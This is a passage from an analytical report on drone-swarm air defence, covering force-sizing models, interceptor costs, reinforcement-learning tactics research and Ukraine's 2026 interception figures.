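| Effective number of attackers | 50 | 41 |
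| Defenders needed | 99 | 83 |

Option B is therefore the better buy if it costs less than about 1.2 times as much per drone as option A. The exponent of 0.6 is approximate. If it were 0.5, the break-even price would be about 1.3 times option A's, and if it were 0.7, about 1.1 times. Option A's figure is probably less reliable than option B's, because option A is close to the shortest range for which the formula works.

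### Why equal swarms did not draw

In one of the sample battles, 40 defenders meet 40 attackers with identical weapons and flight performance. The attackers destroy every defender and then the asset. The only difference between the two sides is that the attackers avoid the defenders. As the swarms meet, the attackers spread out and fly around the defenders, which end up chasing them from behind.

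The formula shows the same disadvantage. With equal weapons, r is 0.83 and the defence needs about 1.65 defenders per attacker to succeed. Poor steering accounts for some of this. The interceptors fly at the centre of a group that is about to split up, and they would presumably do better if each headed for a point ahead of a particular attacker. The 1.65 ratio is specific to these two sets of rules and doesn't show that attackers have a general advantage.

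The penalty for short range is much steeper. If the defenders' range falls far enough, the effective number of attackers rises by a factor of 10 to 100 or more, regardless of the attackers' own range. Clark and colleagues think the cause is probably the distance at which attackers start to swerve. A defender whose weapon has a much shorter range than that rarely gets a shot. They kept the swerving distance the same in every run, so they can't say exactly where the threshold would be for other attackers.

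The simulated penalty would be a serious problem for interceptors that have to touch their targets if real attackers reliably evaded them. But a ramming interceptor is steered at one particular drone, and most propeller-driven Shaheds don't detect it approaching. RUSI's *Options for a NATO Multinational Drone-Interception Squadron* reports that Gerans often carry sensors that detect spotlights and laser designators and trigger a pre-programmed turn or shallow dive. That reaction is cruder than the one in the simulation, where attackers respond to every defender all the time.

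Because the law assumes repeated fire, it is also unsafe to use for one-use interceptors. It can greatly overestimate how many are needed, or give a number that can't possibly be enough. For example, if the defenders have one and a half times the attackers' range and four times their rate of fire, the formula gives about 29 defenders for 100 attackers, but 29 ramming interceptors can't stop more than 29 drones.

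Another of the paper's simulations is closer to how interceptors work when they survive a capture, such as those that carry nets. Attackers scatter in random directions at constant speed and never shoot back, and any defender that gets close enough kills its target and moves on. The method of assigning targets comes from a live competition between American military academies with up to 25 drones a side. Sending each drone after a different enemy and aiming ahead of its target both improved results there.

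In this simulation the defenders always win eventually, so performance is measured by how long they take. That time rises slowly as attackers are added, up to a threshold beyond which it grows in proportion to their number. The number of defenders needed to stay below the threshold rises with the number of attackers to the power two-thirds, so eight times as many attackers require only four times as many defenders. When Clark and colleagues used an optimiser to plan the flight paths, one example needed five defenders instead of the ten used by the ordinary method, and the exponent fell to about one-third. They call this result preliminary. The optimiser may also be too slow to use during an attack, and the simulated attackers never hit an asset, however long the defenders take.

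### Planning with drones that may already be dead

Walton and colleagues instead fix the number of armed defenders and search for the flight paths that give the asset the best chance of survival. The planner has to choose these paths in advance, without knowing which drones will be destroyed. With hundreds of drones, there are too many possible sequences of losses to plan for each one.

Their models therefore give every drone a survival probability that shrinks as the battle goes on. In each time step Δt, attacker i's probability Qᵢ is multiplied by one factor for each defender l:

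Qᵢ(next) = Qᵢ × Πₗ (1 − kᵢₗ × Qₗ × Δt)

Here kᵢₗ is the rate at which defender l would kill attacker i at their current distance, and Qₗ is the probability that the defender has survived to fire. Similar equations cover the defenders and the asset. The optimiser adjusts the defenders' paths to maximise the asset's final probability of survival.

Even in the simplest model, then, a defender that is probably dead does little damage. Ghost herding occurs because attackers still swerve at full strength away from a defender with a 5% chance of being alive. Walton and colleagues compare two corrections. The weighted model multiplies each drone's influence on the others by its survival probability, so a defender with a 5% chance of being alive repels attackers at 5% of full strength. The threshold model keeps a drone's influence at full strength until its survival probability falls to 50%, then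 removes it.

To check the models, the researchers simulated battles in which drones disappear at random, running each case 200 times. In the largest, 200 defenders faced 2,066 equally armed attackers. Both corrected models came close to the random battles, while the simplest one greatly overestimated the asset's chances of survival. The researchers then compared the models on four smaller cases, two with too few defenders and two with enough, using the same flight paths in every model. The corrected models correctly predicted whether the asset would survive in all four cases and, where it didn't, roughly when it was destroyed. The simplest model predicted that it would survive every time.

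Tsatsanifos, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling and Control of Large-Scale Adversarial Swarm Engagements*, had already found the same error with 50 drones on each side. The newer work also examines force size, where the error matters most. A planner who trusted the simplest model's figure of 21 defenders against 50 attackers would probably lose all 21 defenders and the asset.

The corrected models give lower numbers of defenders than the fitted law, but the comparison is only suggestive because the two studies use different formulas for how kills fall off with distance and different tests of success. For 50 attackers with 10% more range than the defenders, the law gives about 97 defenders and the corrected models give no more than 65. If the defenders have the 10% advantage, the law gives about 69 and the corrected models no more than 37. Better flight paths may account for much of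 the gap.

None of these force sizes has been calibrated against real drones. The random battles test whether the shortcut reproduces the full model, and the full model could still be wrong about how drones fight. The planner also has to know the attackers' tactics and weapons beforehand.

### What the weapons cost

How many interceptors are enough for a real defence depends heavily on price. Estimates of the attack drones' cost are rough. CSIS's *Calculating the Cost-Effectiveness of Russia’s Drone Strikes* cites one expert who put the Shahed at $20,000 to $30,000 and another who estimated about $80,000 after inspecting its components. Jet-powered drones are thought to cost several times as much as the older Gerans, according to Meduza's *Putin claims that Ukraine has no ‘antidote’ to Russia’s new jet-powered drones* (2026).

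The cheapest Ukrainian interceptors cost about $1,000, according to Livingstone's *These are Ukraine's $1,000 interceptor drones the Pentagon wants to buy* (2026). Just Security's *How Ukraine Became a Drone Superpower* gives a price of about $2,500 for a Sting. CSIS's *Cost and Value in Air and Missile Defense Intercepts* gives $2 million for the US Navy's Standard Missile-2. *The Indispensable Interceptor*, a Modern War Institute article by a US Army air defence officer, gives $4 million for the newest Patriot missile and $9 million for the larger SM-3, which is built to stop ballistic missiles.

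| Weapon | Approximate price |
|---|---|
| Ukrainian interceptor drone | $1,000 to $5,000 |
| Shahed or propeller-driven Geran | $20,000 to $80,000 |
| Standard Missile-2 | $2 million |
| Newest Patriot missile | $4 million |
| SM-3 | $9 million |

If a Shahed costs $35,000, which is within the range of the estimates, one Patriot missile costs as much as 114 Shaheds, and one Shahed costs as much as 14 Stings. Such comparisons explain why so many armies now want interceptor drones, but they are misleading in several ways.

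### What the price ratio leaves out

Razom UA's *Ukraine 400 Times More Effective at Intercepting “Shaheds”* quotes President Zelenskyy as saying that an interceptor costs $3,000 to $5,000 but that stopping a Shahed costs about $10,000. Ukraine may be using two or three interceptors for each Shahed, or his figure may include other expenses. Estimates of a Shahed's price are two to eight times that $10,000, so the exchange still favours Ukraine. It would not favour Ukraine if the target were a convincing decoy that cost less than $10,000.

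Firing extra interceptors at each attacker raises the cost further, but the total can still be less than the cost of the attacking drones if the interceptors are cheap. In the earlier example, the defence needed 223 interceptors to be 95% sure of stopping 50 attackers without checking the result of each shot. At $2,500 each, they cost about $560,000, against $1.75 million for 50 Shaheds. Firing two Patriot missiles at each Shahed would cost $400 million. The cost of the interceptors themselves is therefore unlikely to limit a defence built on Stings.

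People and sensors are harder to supply, and the price of an interceptor drone doesn't include them. Radars, microphones and other sensors have to work every night whether or not an attack comes. Before it had interceptors in quantity, Ukraine relied heavily on mobile teams with machine guns and searchlights. Their ammunition was very cheap, but RUSI's *Octopus Adds an Additional Layer to Ukraine’s Air Defences* estimates that the teams took up about 50,000 personnel, an enormous number for a country short of soldiers. Russian drones then began to fly too high for the guns.

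Fighter aircraft have a similar problem. RUSI says Ukraine's F-16s have shot down well over 1,000 attack drones since 2024. This used up much of their airframe life, leaving less for other missions, and caused maintenance backlogs, on top of a serious shortage of missiles.

The purchase price of a missile in stock can understate its cost. A Patriot missile fired at a drone can't be fired at a ballistic missile the next night, and an interceptor drone can't replace it in that role. The Modern War Institute article notes that during Iran's attack of October 2024, Israel let through some missiles it judged less destructive in order to save interceptors. In a long war, a missile should be valued by the damage it could prevent later, which may be much more than its $4 million purchase price.

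According to CSIS, a warship can fire only what it loaded in port, and crews load mainly for the most dangerous threats. If drones attack instead, the ship may have to use an expensive missile on them. Cheaper weapons also tend to have shorter range, so they may protect the ship but not the merchant vessels around it. The USS Gravely once destroyed an anti-ship missile with its close-range gun, probably for less than the incoming missile cost, but only after the missile had come within a mile of the ship, which is worth about $2 billion.

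This brings in the value of whatever the attacker is trying to hit. Both CSIS and the Modern War Institute article argue that the sensible comparison is between the interceptor and the loss it prevents. As a rule, an interceptor is worth using if

chance of a hit on the asset × damage from that hit × chance of interception > cost of the interceptor

where the cost includes any later use the defender gives up. Suppose a drone has a 50% chance of destroying a transformer worth $10 million, and an interceptor has an 80% chance of stopping the drone. The interceptor prevents $4 million of expected damage, so a Patriot missile just breaks even, and only if nobody will need it for something worse. A $2,500 interceptor is worth using whenever the possible damage is more than $6,250. Very few targets that anyone would defend are worth less than that.

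Comparing an interceptor's cost with the value of what it protects is right for a single engagement, but it can justify almost any spending if repeated for every engagement. A defender that pays $4 million every night to save $5 million still needs to find $4 million every night. CSIS acknowledges this, saying that the United States can't keep intercepting Houthi missiles indefinitely and that the interceptors give it time to end the threat in some other way. Over a long campaign, the cost ratio matters because it affects which side runs short first.

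Interception also raises the attacker's cost for each drone that gets through. According to CSIS's *Drone Saturation*, Russia has often accepted the loss of more than 75% of its drones. At $35,000 per drone, each one that gets through costs $140,000 if 75% are lost and $350,000 if 90% are lost. Both figures are still below the price of a large missile, and perhaps below the cost of the damage done. Even if every interception costs the defender less than the attacker, the attacker may still be able to afford to continue the campaign.

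### Jet drones and the limits of production

Meduza points out that Russia gave up the Geran's main advantage, its low price, when it turned to jet-powered drones to get past cheap interceptors. Whether this was a good trade depends on what Ukraine uses to stop them. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine spent three years learning to catch Russian drones* argues that higher speed is mainly a problem for interceptor drones, because Ukraine's missiles already shoot down cruise missiles routinely. Stopping one jet drone costs between $2,000 and $4 million, according to Mukhina (2026), in *Ukraine’s top war charity names only way to save $25,000*. If a jet drone costs three times as much as a $35,000 Shahed, stopping it with $10,000 of interceptors costs about a tenth of the drone's price, while using a Patriot missile costs nearly 40 times that price.

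Production is a tighter limit than money. RUSI cites a Ukrainian intelligence estimate that Russia builds about 3,000 jet-powered drones a month. Using one Patriot missile on each would cost $12 billion a month, and Lockheed Martin makes only about 600 of the most advanced type a year, enough for six days at that rate. The makers of the Sting interceptor build more than 10,000 a month, although most of those are too slow to chase the newest jet-powered drones.

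One possible way to reduce the cost is to reuse the aircraft that carries the weapons. Airbus is developing Bird of Prey, an aircraft that launches from a catapult, fires small missiles at attack drones and returns. In a demonstration in March 2026, it found and engaged a target drone. Airbus expects reuse to keep the cost of each engagement low, which is plausible if the aircraft survives many flights and the missiles are cheap. Such a defence would also be somewhat closer to the armed swarms in the simulations, since one aircraft could stop several attackers.

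The other response is a faster interceptor that is still cheap enough to lose. Serhiy Rakhmanin, a member of the Ukrainian parliament's defence committee, thinks designing one is feasible but building it cheaply in large numbers is the real obstacle (*Mass-producing affordable drone interceptors is Ukraine's next major hurdle*, The New Voice of Ukraine, 2026). Even if each interceptor cost $20,000 and each kill took three, the total of $60,000 would be less than the $105,000 price of a jet drone.

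## Tactics learned by machines

In simulations by Clark and colleagues, a poor steering rule was enough to lose an even fight, so better tactics can help as much as extra interceptors. Reinforcement learning finds tactics by trial and error. A program plays through thousands or millions of simulated engagements and adjusts itself to score more points. The designers write only the simulator and the reward, which is the rule for awarding points. The result is a policy, usually a neural network, that maps observations to actions.

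Learned policies can work at different levels. *Reinforcement Learning for Decision-Level Interception Prioritization in Drone Swarm Defense* (Palmas, 2025) trains a policy to choose targets for the weapons at a defended site. *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Gavin and Bronz, 2026) trains three quadcopters with nets to catch a fourth. At the lowest level, *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (van Hamersveld, Smeur and Kriachko, 2026) trains a policy to fly a single interceptor through terminal guidance.

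| | Palmas | Gavin and Bronz | van Hamersveld and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observes | Noisy positions and warhead sizes of 50 drones, state of each weapon | Its own motion, the other aircraft, the arena walls | A filtered camera estimate of the target, its uncertainty, its own motion |
| Chooses | A target for each weapon | Thrust and turning rates | Throttle and control surfaces |
| Gains or loses points for | Damage to the site | Catches, crashes, collisions, distance from the target | Closing in, hitting early, keeping the target in view, flying smoothly |

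Training usually counts a later reward for less than an immediate one. The policy of van Hamersveld and colleagues makes 50 choices a second, so at the standard discount factor of 0.99 per choice, a reward ten seconds away counts for 0.7% of its full value. They raised the factor to 0.999, which brings this to 61%, so that the policy would plan further ahead.

Training many interceptors together is harder than training one. The number of joint choices grows quickly with each interceptor added. Four weapons with 50 possible targets each have 6.25 million combinations at every step. Each interceptor's best move also depends on what the others do, and they are all still learning. If one learns to cover the north because its partner covers the south, what it learned no longer works when the partner moves north. It is also hard to measure how much each interceptor contributed. If the whole team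 scores when one member stops a drone, a member that did nothing scores too.

The usual remedy is to share information during training but not in flight. A second network, which estimates how good each situation is, receives information about every aircraft. The policy receives only what a single interceptor could observe, so it doesn't need the shared information in flight. Aircraft of the same type often use copies of one policy, which is trained on the experience of all of them. Palmas avoids most of these problems by having one policy direct all the weapons.

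### Learned target priorities

Palmas simulates a site 200 metres across with three circular zones worth 2, 5 and 10 points. Fifty drones approach along zigzag paths at up to 10, 20 or 30 m/s, so the fastest can arrive in three or four seconds. The defence has four weapons, which must turn to face a target and lock on before firing, then recharge for half a second after each shot. The weapons are fixed in place and have unlimited ammunition, so the defence is closer to a gun battery than to an interceptor swarm.

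The policy receives noisy position data, and its estimates of warhead size are often wrong. It has no direct data on where any drone is going, but it can calculate a course from earlier positions. It loses points only when a drone hits a zone, in proportion to the zone's value and the drone's explosive power.

Palmas compared it with a hand-written rule over 500 simulated attacks.

| | Hand-written rule | Learned policy |
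|---|---|---|
| Share of possible damage done | 52.1% | 40.7% |
| Time weapons spent locked on a target | 53.3% | 66.8% |
| Use of available weapons | 55.0% | 63.3% |

The learned policy cut damage by 22%, although the drones still did two-fifths of the possible damage. Palmas describes the policy as engaging threats earlier, sharing the work among the weapons and protecting the most valuable zone at the expense of the others. Part of the gain probably comes from less time spent turning, because the rule gives each drone the same score for every weapon, regardless of how far each weapon would have to turn.

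More seriously, the rule as printed favors the least valuable zone. It divides a drone's distance from each of the three zones by that zone's value and radius, adds the results, and gives priority to the drone with the lowest total. Distance from the least valuable zone therefore counts ten times as much as distance from the most valuable one. A drone directly over the zone worth 2 points scores 0.9, while an identical drone over the zone worth 10 scores 2.9 and gets lower priority. Unless the code differs from the printed formula, the learned policy beat a rule that ranked the zones wrongly. Palmas lists an alternative that looks better, which scores each drone by its distance to impact and the value of the zone, but reports no result for it. The study shows that learning can produce sensible priorities, but it is weak evidence that learned priorities beat good rules.

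### What the reward counts

A reward for each drone shot down and a penalty for each drone that gets through can amount to the same instruction. Suppose ten drones attack and each one is either shot down or gets through. Shooting down seven scores plus seven with the reward and minus three with the penalty. The two scores always differ by ten, so they rank every outcome in the same order.

A reward per kill and a penalty per leaker are not equivalent when the defence can drive attackers away or when some attackers are harmless. Like the interception rate, a reward per kill gives no credit for driving an attacker away and counts harmless attackers the same as dangerous ones. In Palmas's simulation, the drones' aim points cover the whole defended area, so some drones would hit nothing of value, and a reward per kill would teach the policy to shoot at them. The two also differ under discounting,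 because a discounted reward per kill favours quick kills, while a discounted penalty per leaker can be reduced by delaying the leaker.

A reward for saving the asset is closest to what a defender of one fragile target wants, but it is the hardest to learn from. An untrained policy that stopped each drone 20% of the time would stop all ten drones in an attack about once in ten million attempts, so it would almost never receive the reward. Designers therefore add smaller rewards for progress, but the policy may learn to collect those instead of saving the asset.

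*Model-Based Stochastic Search for Large Scale Optimization of Multi-Agent UAV Swarms* (Fan, Theodorou and Reeder, 2018) shows how the choice of rewards shapes an attack. In it, 50 fixed-wing aircraft attacked a base guarded by 20 quadcopters. The attackers earned 10 points for each kill and 50 for each aircraft that crashed into the base, with a tiny penalty for ending far away. They learned to approach in a V-formation, then some dived on the base while others stayed to fight the guards. If a defender instead gained 10 points for each kill and lost 50 for each hit on the base, it would gain by letting one drone through if that led to six more kills.

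When both teams learned at once, they ended up wiping each other out with tied scores. Fan and colleagues think each side was trying to destroy as many opponents as possible before they could attack the base, which scores more. The reward also doesn't penalize a team for its own losses, which makes the result less surprising.

A small change in the reward can alter the whole formation. In *A Scalable Reinforcement Learning Approach for Attack Allocation*, Demir and Ure (2022) simulated 50 defenders against 50 attackers arriving in two waves. When rewarded only for eliminating attackers, the defenders split into three groups, two of which raced ahead to the second wave. When also rewarded for outnumbering each attacker locally, they stayed together and dealt with the first wave before the second. Staying together may be right for armed drones that fight repeatedly, but it would often waste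 interceptors that ram their targets.

Defenders can also earn rewards without destroying attackers. In *Task-Oriented Formation Decision via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they herd the attacking swarm and earn points for keeping their formation between it and the protected area, with the formation's open side facing the swarm. Adjusting the weight of each goal as the situation changed worked better than using fixed weights.

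Small, frequent bonuses often cause problems in training. Selmonaj, Szehr and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Aerial Combat Tactics through Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained simulated fighter aircraft to escape. In one version, an aircraft earned 0.1 points for every time step it spent far from its opponents and lost 2 points if they destroyed it, so twenty safe steps offset the penalty for being shot down. These aircraft survived for less time than those that received only penalties. Adding speed to the bonus made them leave the permitted area more often.

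An interceptor could have the same problem if it earned points for every second spent near its target, because it would score more by following the target than by hitting it. Van Hamersveld and colleagues prevent this by making the bonus for a hit proportional to the time left in the engagement. Every policy they trained opened the throttle fully at the start, and none learned to slow down after losing sight of the target for a while until the researchers reduced the reward for speed and increased the reward for keeping the target in view.

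*UC-PSRO* (Jiang, 2026) describes an attacking swarm that learned to hover at a safe distance for the whole mission. The reward penalised it for coming within the defenders' detection range, even where they couldn't shoot, and the policy received no direct information about where its objective was. More training didn't help. Jiang had to fix the reward and the observations, and lowered the share of the swarm that had to reach the objective together from 50% to 30%.

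### Penalties for hitting one's own side

Penalizing friendly fire more heavily can make teams more cautious. In the base version of the air-combat study, an aircraft earned between 1 and 2 points for destroying an opponent and lost 2 for destroying a friend. Selmonaj and colleagues then tried taking 2 points from the victim as well, so that aircraft would also learn to keep out of one another's way. In fights of two against two, friendly kills fell, but the teams became more cautious and more fights ended in a draw. The researchers kept the original reward because it gave better combat results.

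They also tried giving each aircraft half of its teammates' points, which did worst of all. The more agile type of aircraft did better while the other type did worse, which they take as a sign that some aircraft were relying on points their teammates earned. Gavin and Bronz, however, reward all three of their pursuers for a catch, and the pursuers learn to work together. Sharing may be easier there because the pursuers are identical and have only one target.

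The friendly-fire result means that the number of wins is the wrong measure for an air defence, not that a defence should tolerate hitting its own side. The study counted a fight as a draw if both teams had survivors. An air defence might count that as a success if the asset was intact and no friendly aircraft had come down.

Penalizing a policy for destroying friends doesn't rule out risky shots, because any finite penalty leaves some risk worth taking. Suppose destroying an enemy earns 1.5 points and destroying a friend loses 2. A shot with a 50% chance of hitting an enemy and a 25% chance of hitting a friend gains 0.25 points on average, so the policy should take it. If the penalty were 20 points, the policy should hold fire, but it should shoot if the risk to the friend were only 3%.

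A system that must not hit its own side therefore needs a limit outside the reward. Palmas's simulation already removes downed drones from the list of possible targets, which made training about ten times faster. The same mechanism could remove every aircraft that the defence hasn't identified as hostile. Fan and colleagues used a similar safeguard against collisions. If an aircraft was about to hit a teammate or the ground, a hand-written check replaced the network's heading with a safe one.

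Designers should apply such limits during training, or the policy may come to depend on moves that the limits later forbid. The limits can't correct a wrong identification, however.

### Training against an opponent that also learns

A policy trained only against scripted attackers may do badly against any other kind. In self-play, the opponent learns too. This works well in games such as Go, but the two sides can end up repeating the same strategies without improving.

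The earlier example with one interceptor and two districts shows why. If the defender always guards the first district, the attacker learns to hit the second. The defender then learns to guard the second, and the attacker goes back to the first. Each side keeps finding a good reply to the other's latest policy and forgetting what it learned before.

Policy-space response oracles avoid this by keeping the old policies:

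1. Play every defender policy against every attacker policy and record the results in a table.
2. Calculate from the table how often each side should use each of its policies.
3. Train a new policy for each side against the other side's mixture. The training method used here is the "oracle".
4. Add the new policies to the collection and repeat.

In the example, the table soon contains two policies for each side. In the solution, the defender guards the first district two-thirds of the time, as before, and the attacker hits it one-third of the time. No new policy can improve on this, so the process can stop. In a realistic simulation, each new policy may take hours to train and may not be the best reply.

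Prioritised self-play is simpler. Each side trains partly against the opponent's latest policy and partly against old ones, favouring those that beat it most often. Gavin and Bronz tested several kinds of training, running 10,000 simulated engagements for each pairing. The table shows the share of engagements in which the three pursuers caught the evader within ten seconds without crashing.

| Pursuers | Scripted evader | Evader from ordinary self-play | Evader from prioritised self-play |
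|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written guidance with collision avoidance | 71.9% | 64.7% | 20.0% |
| Trained only on the scripted evader | 65.2% | 23.0% | 3.5% |
| Ordinary self-play | 69.3% | 50.9% | 22.5% |
| Prioritised self-play | 88.1% | 93.3% | 88.4% |

Prioritised self-play was clearly the best method tested. The 88.4% catch rate slightly overstates the pursuers' ability, because they and the evader came from the same training process. The 93.3% catch rate against an evader from a different process is better evidence that they can handle unfamiliar tactics. They also caught another evader, which controlled its speed and direction rather than its thrust and turning, 76.9% of the time.

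The hand-written guidance beat the policy trained on the scripted evader, even against that same evader, and did better than ordinary self-play in two of the three columns. In this experiment, training a policy was worthwhile only with the right kind of opponent.

The simulation still differs considerably from air defence. The pursuers know exactly where the evader is, and the evader has no target to attack. The evader must also stay inside a box 12 metres across, partly because an earlier version learned to hide along the walls, where pursuers tended not to follow. Crashes also account for much of the difference in the table. The pursuers trained on the scripted evader crashed in 84% of their engagements with the strongest evader, which escaped them in only 12%.

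Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgilePE*, got a different result with one pursuer and one evader. After the same amount of training, ordinary self-play had the best average scores for both roles, ahead of two methods that used old opponents. But self-play showed signs of forgetting. In one run, the pursuer kept a fixed evader in view 73% of the time after 10,000 updates but only 54% by the end. The study had just two training runs per method and rewarded keeping the opponent in view rather than catching it, so it doesn't refute Gavin and Bronz, but it suggests that no method of choosing opponents is always best.

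Jiang's study has the most discouraging results for response oracles. It trained 25 attacking drones to reach an objective past three fixed air-defence sites and three mobile interceptors, and ran each method five times. The ranges cover different levels of radio failure.

| Method | Missions that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Hand-written rule | 100% |
| Ordinary learning against scripted defenders | 23–35% |
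| The same, with random radio failures in training | 35–62% |
| The same as ordinary learning, with changing mission priorities | 0–4% |
| Full method, including response oracles | 0–1% |

Jiang concludes that response oracles and changing priorities greatly slow learning within a fixed training budget. That is plausible, since both keep changing what the policy must learn. But the separate effect of response oracles is unknown, because changing priorities alone cut success almost to zero and no version used response oracles by themselves. Scores were still improving when training stopped.

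Response oracles are supposed to make up for slower training by producing policies that are harder to exploit. To test this, Jiang froze two finished attacking policies and trained a new defender to beat each one. The results were too noisy to show any difference. The new defenders may also have had too little training to find any weaknesses in the attackers.

### From simulation to flight

Some of these policies have been tested on real drones. Tang and colleagues ran their pursuer and evader on two quadrotors without further training and flew ten trials, nearly 15 minutes in all, without a crash. The pursuer kept the evader in view 64.1% of the time, compared with 63.8% in simulation, although results varied about three times as much between real flights as between simulated ones. *Learned Controllers for Agile Quadrotors in Pursuit-Evasion Games* (2025) reports 42 flights with quadrotors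 weighing about 40 grams, including captures of evaders flying at 3.3 m/s. Its pursuers and evaders had trained against populations of opponents, which gave more balanced results than training against only the latest opponent.

These flights show that learned flying skills can still work with real motors and real delays. They provide less evidence about finding a target. In Tang and colleagues' trials, a tracking system in the room measured the aircraft's positions 200 times a second. The arena was 6 metres wide, and coming close to the evader didn't count as a capture.

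Van Hamersveld and colleagues went further by using an onboard camera outdoors. Their interceptor and target were the same type of small fixed-wing aircraft, with a wingspan of 1.7 metres. The target flew a rectangular course at 90 metres while a pilot added evasive turns. The learned policy intercepted such targets in real flight. In training, coming within 3 metres of the target counted as an interception.

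Developing the policy took a lot of human work. It couldn't learn from raw camera detections, so the researchers added a filter that estimates the target's position and motion. Training started with slow, nearby targets and got harder over ten stages, but it stalled at the eighth. The camera software was also less reliable outdoors than the researchers had expected, especially when the target had a thin profile against a cluttered background. They therefore practised on virtual targets that a program drew into the camera's data before trying a real aircraft.

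The paper reports only one of more than 120 trained policies, the one that succeeded in flight. That is reasonable for showing that the approach can work, but a buyer can't tell from it how often the next training run would succeed. The policy beat two standard guidance rules under most conditions, but only in simulation. The interceptor's top speed was about 40 m/s, slower than an early Shahed.

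None of these flights involved a team dividing several attackers among its members. Evidence for learned swarm tactics still comes almost entirely from simulation, often with simplified physics. In the air-combat study, for example, all the aircraft stay at one height and change speed without detailed aerodynamics. These simplifications matter less for choosing targets than for flying. Scripted attackers are also less of a flaw because most Shaheds follow stored routes.

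### Testing against unknown tactics

Ordinary testing can measure a policy's performance very precisely and still mislead. Gavin and Bronz's pursuers, trained against a scripted evader, caught it in 65% of ten thousand trials, with a margin of error of about one percentage point. Against an evader they hadn't encountered, their catch rate was 3.5%. More trials against the scripted evader would have narrowed the margin of error without revealing this weakness.

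The same problem affects safety tests. If testers see no friendly hits in 1,000 simulated attacks, they can be 95% confident that such hits occur in fewer than about one attack in 330. But this applies only to attacks like those in the test, and an enemy can choose a different kind. Training an opponent to look for weaknesses, as Jiang did, is a better test. Designers can fix any weakness it finds, but if it finds none, they can't be sure the policy is sound, because the search may have been too weak.

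Explicit rules can fail against new tactics too, as the hand-written guidance did against the strongest evader, but engineers can often see why. For example, the formula for Palmas's baseline shows that it favours the wrong zone, even without running it. A similar mistake inside a network with tens of thousands of parameters would be much harder to find. Rules also don't vary from one training run to the next, while the success rate of Jiang's best learned method had a standard deviation of around 30 percentage points between runs.

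Rules currently look better supported than learning for choosing targets. Allen's planner did well without any training, and existing solvers can assign a few dozen interceptors in a fraction of a second, so a trained network's speed adds little. Learning may still help when a good choice depends on what happens several shots later, but a trained network would need to outperform Allen's planner or one of these solvers, not just a weak rule.

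The case for learning is stronger in the last seconds of an engagement, when the camera picture is noisy, the target may disappear from view, and the interceptor has to keep flying without stalling. Good rules for handling all of this together are hard to write, and the camera-guided flights give some evidence that a network can do it. A mistake at this stage also does less harm if a separate system has already chosen the target and can call off the attack.

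Attackers' tactics change within months, so any learned policy would need regular updates. Testing each update could take much longer than training it. Gavin and Bronz trained both sides in about five and a half hours on one computer, but retraining can change a network's behaviour even in situations unrelated to the new tactic. A retrained policy therefore has to go through all its tests again, whereas an engineer who changes one rule can usually concentrate on the cases it affects.

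## What the air war over Ukraine showed in 2026

In 2026, Russia switched much of its attack drone force from propellers to jets within a few months. Ukraine's interceptor crews had learned to stop slow drones very reliably, but they were less successful against the faster jet-powered drones.

The air war mostly tested individually flown interceptors in large numbers. Butterworth-Hayes (2026), in *Counter-UAS industry briefing (2)*, calls remote piloting "still ubiquitous" in Ukraine, so the results are only indirect evidence about swarm coordination. They show how well cheap interceptors do when people divide the targets among crews, but not how much better they would do if the interceptors divided the targets themselves. Measuring that difference would require knowing how often two crews chased the same drone, or how often a drone got through while a crew within reach was idle, and the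 official totals include neither figure.

### Interceptors in large numbers

Manufacturers launched more than 30 new types of interceptor in the first three months of the year, according to Butterworth-Hayes. *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026), a review of the year by the Ukrainian data-journalism site Texty, reports that crews flew nearly 55% more interceptor sorties in March than in February. Ukraine's defence ministry said its forces intercepted or suppressed 5,833 of 6,462 drones in March, or 90%. Government figures seem to show that interceptors accounted for about 70% of these successes, electronic warfare for 10 to 25%, and machine-gun teams for the rest.

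Russia launched 2,500 drones in the week of 11 to 17 May. The Kyiv Independent's *As Russia turns to jet-powered drones, Ukraine scrambles for new interceptor tech* (2026) reports nearly 7,500 launches for the whole month and an interception rate that peaked at around 95%. At that peak rate, about 125 of the 2,500 drones would have got through.

This is good evidence that cheap interceptors work against slow drones, even without coordinating with one another in flight. Harasym and colleagues also read the drop in launches after May as a sign that Ukraine had gained the upper hand, but that is only part of the explanation. Frontliner's *Over 8,000 drones a month* (2026) suggests other causes, including empty stocks after a record month, Ukrainian strikes on factories, and Russia's conversion of production lines to make jet-powered drones. The conversion, though, was probably a response to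 the interceptors.

### The switch to jets

In early June Oleksandr Syrskyi, then Ukraine's commander-in-chief, said that Russia planned to raise the share of jet-powered drones among its strike drones to 50%. Russia launched about 350 jet drones that month and 1,500 in July. By August, Ukrainian military intelligence believed that Russia was building more jet drones than propeller-driven Gerans. Many of the jet drones came by day. On 20 August, after an overnight bombardment had killed 15 people in Kyiv, a steady stream of drones attacked the city in daylight and killed two more.

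President Zelenskyy said that Ukraine intercepted about 55% of the 2,730 jet-powered drones launched in September (Fenbert, *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says*, 2026). The Armed Forces of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defence neutralised over 4,800 russian Shahed drones in October* (2026) gives interception rates of 66% for jets and 89% for propeller-driven Shaheds that month. It doesn't give the number of jets, but its percentages and its overall total of 4,859 interceptions out of 6,473 drones imply about 3,900. In the last full week of November, Ukraine stopped 871 of 1,126 jets, according to the h.ua news digest *Українські сили оборони знешкодили 83% російських БпЛА за тиждень 22–28 листопада* (2026).

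| Period | Jets launched | Share stopped | Jets that got through |
|---|---|---|---|
| September | 2,730 | 55% | about 1,230 |
| October | about 3,900 | 66% | about 1,330 |
| 22–28 November | 1,126 | 77% | 255 |

On 6 December Mykhailo Drapatyi, the current commander-in-chief, said Ukraine was intercepting at least 80% of jet-powered drones and 95 to 100% of propeller-driven Shaheds, depending on the weather. He still called the remaining 20% of jet-powered drones "a bloody awful situation".

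The table supports him. The share of jets that Ukraine stopped rose by 22 percentage points in about two months, but Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week*, counts 255 jets that still got through in that November week, along with roughly 70 other drones. At that rate, about 1,100 jets would get through in a month, only a tenth fewer than in September, because Russia made up for most of the improvement by launching more. Jets were nearly 60% of the drones launched that week and almost four-fifths of those that got through.

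### Fewer attempts, and more work for fighters

The new jets outrun a Sting, so an interceptor that could once chase its target now has to be ahead of it already.

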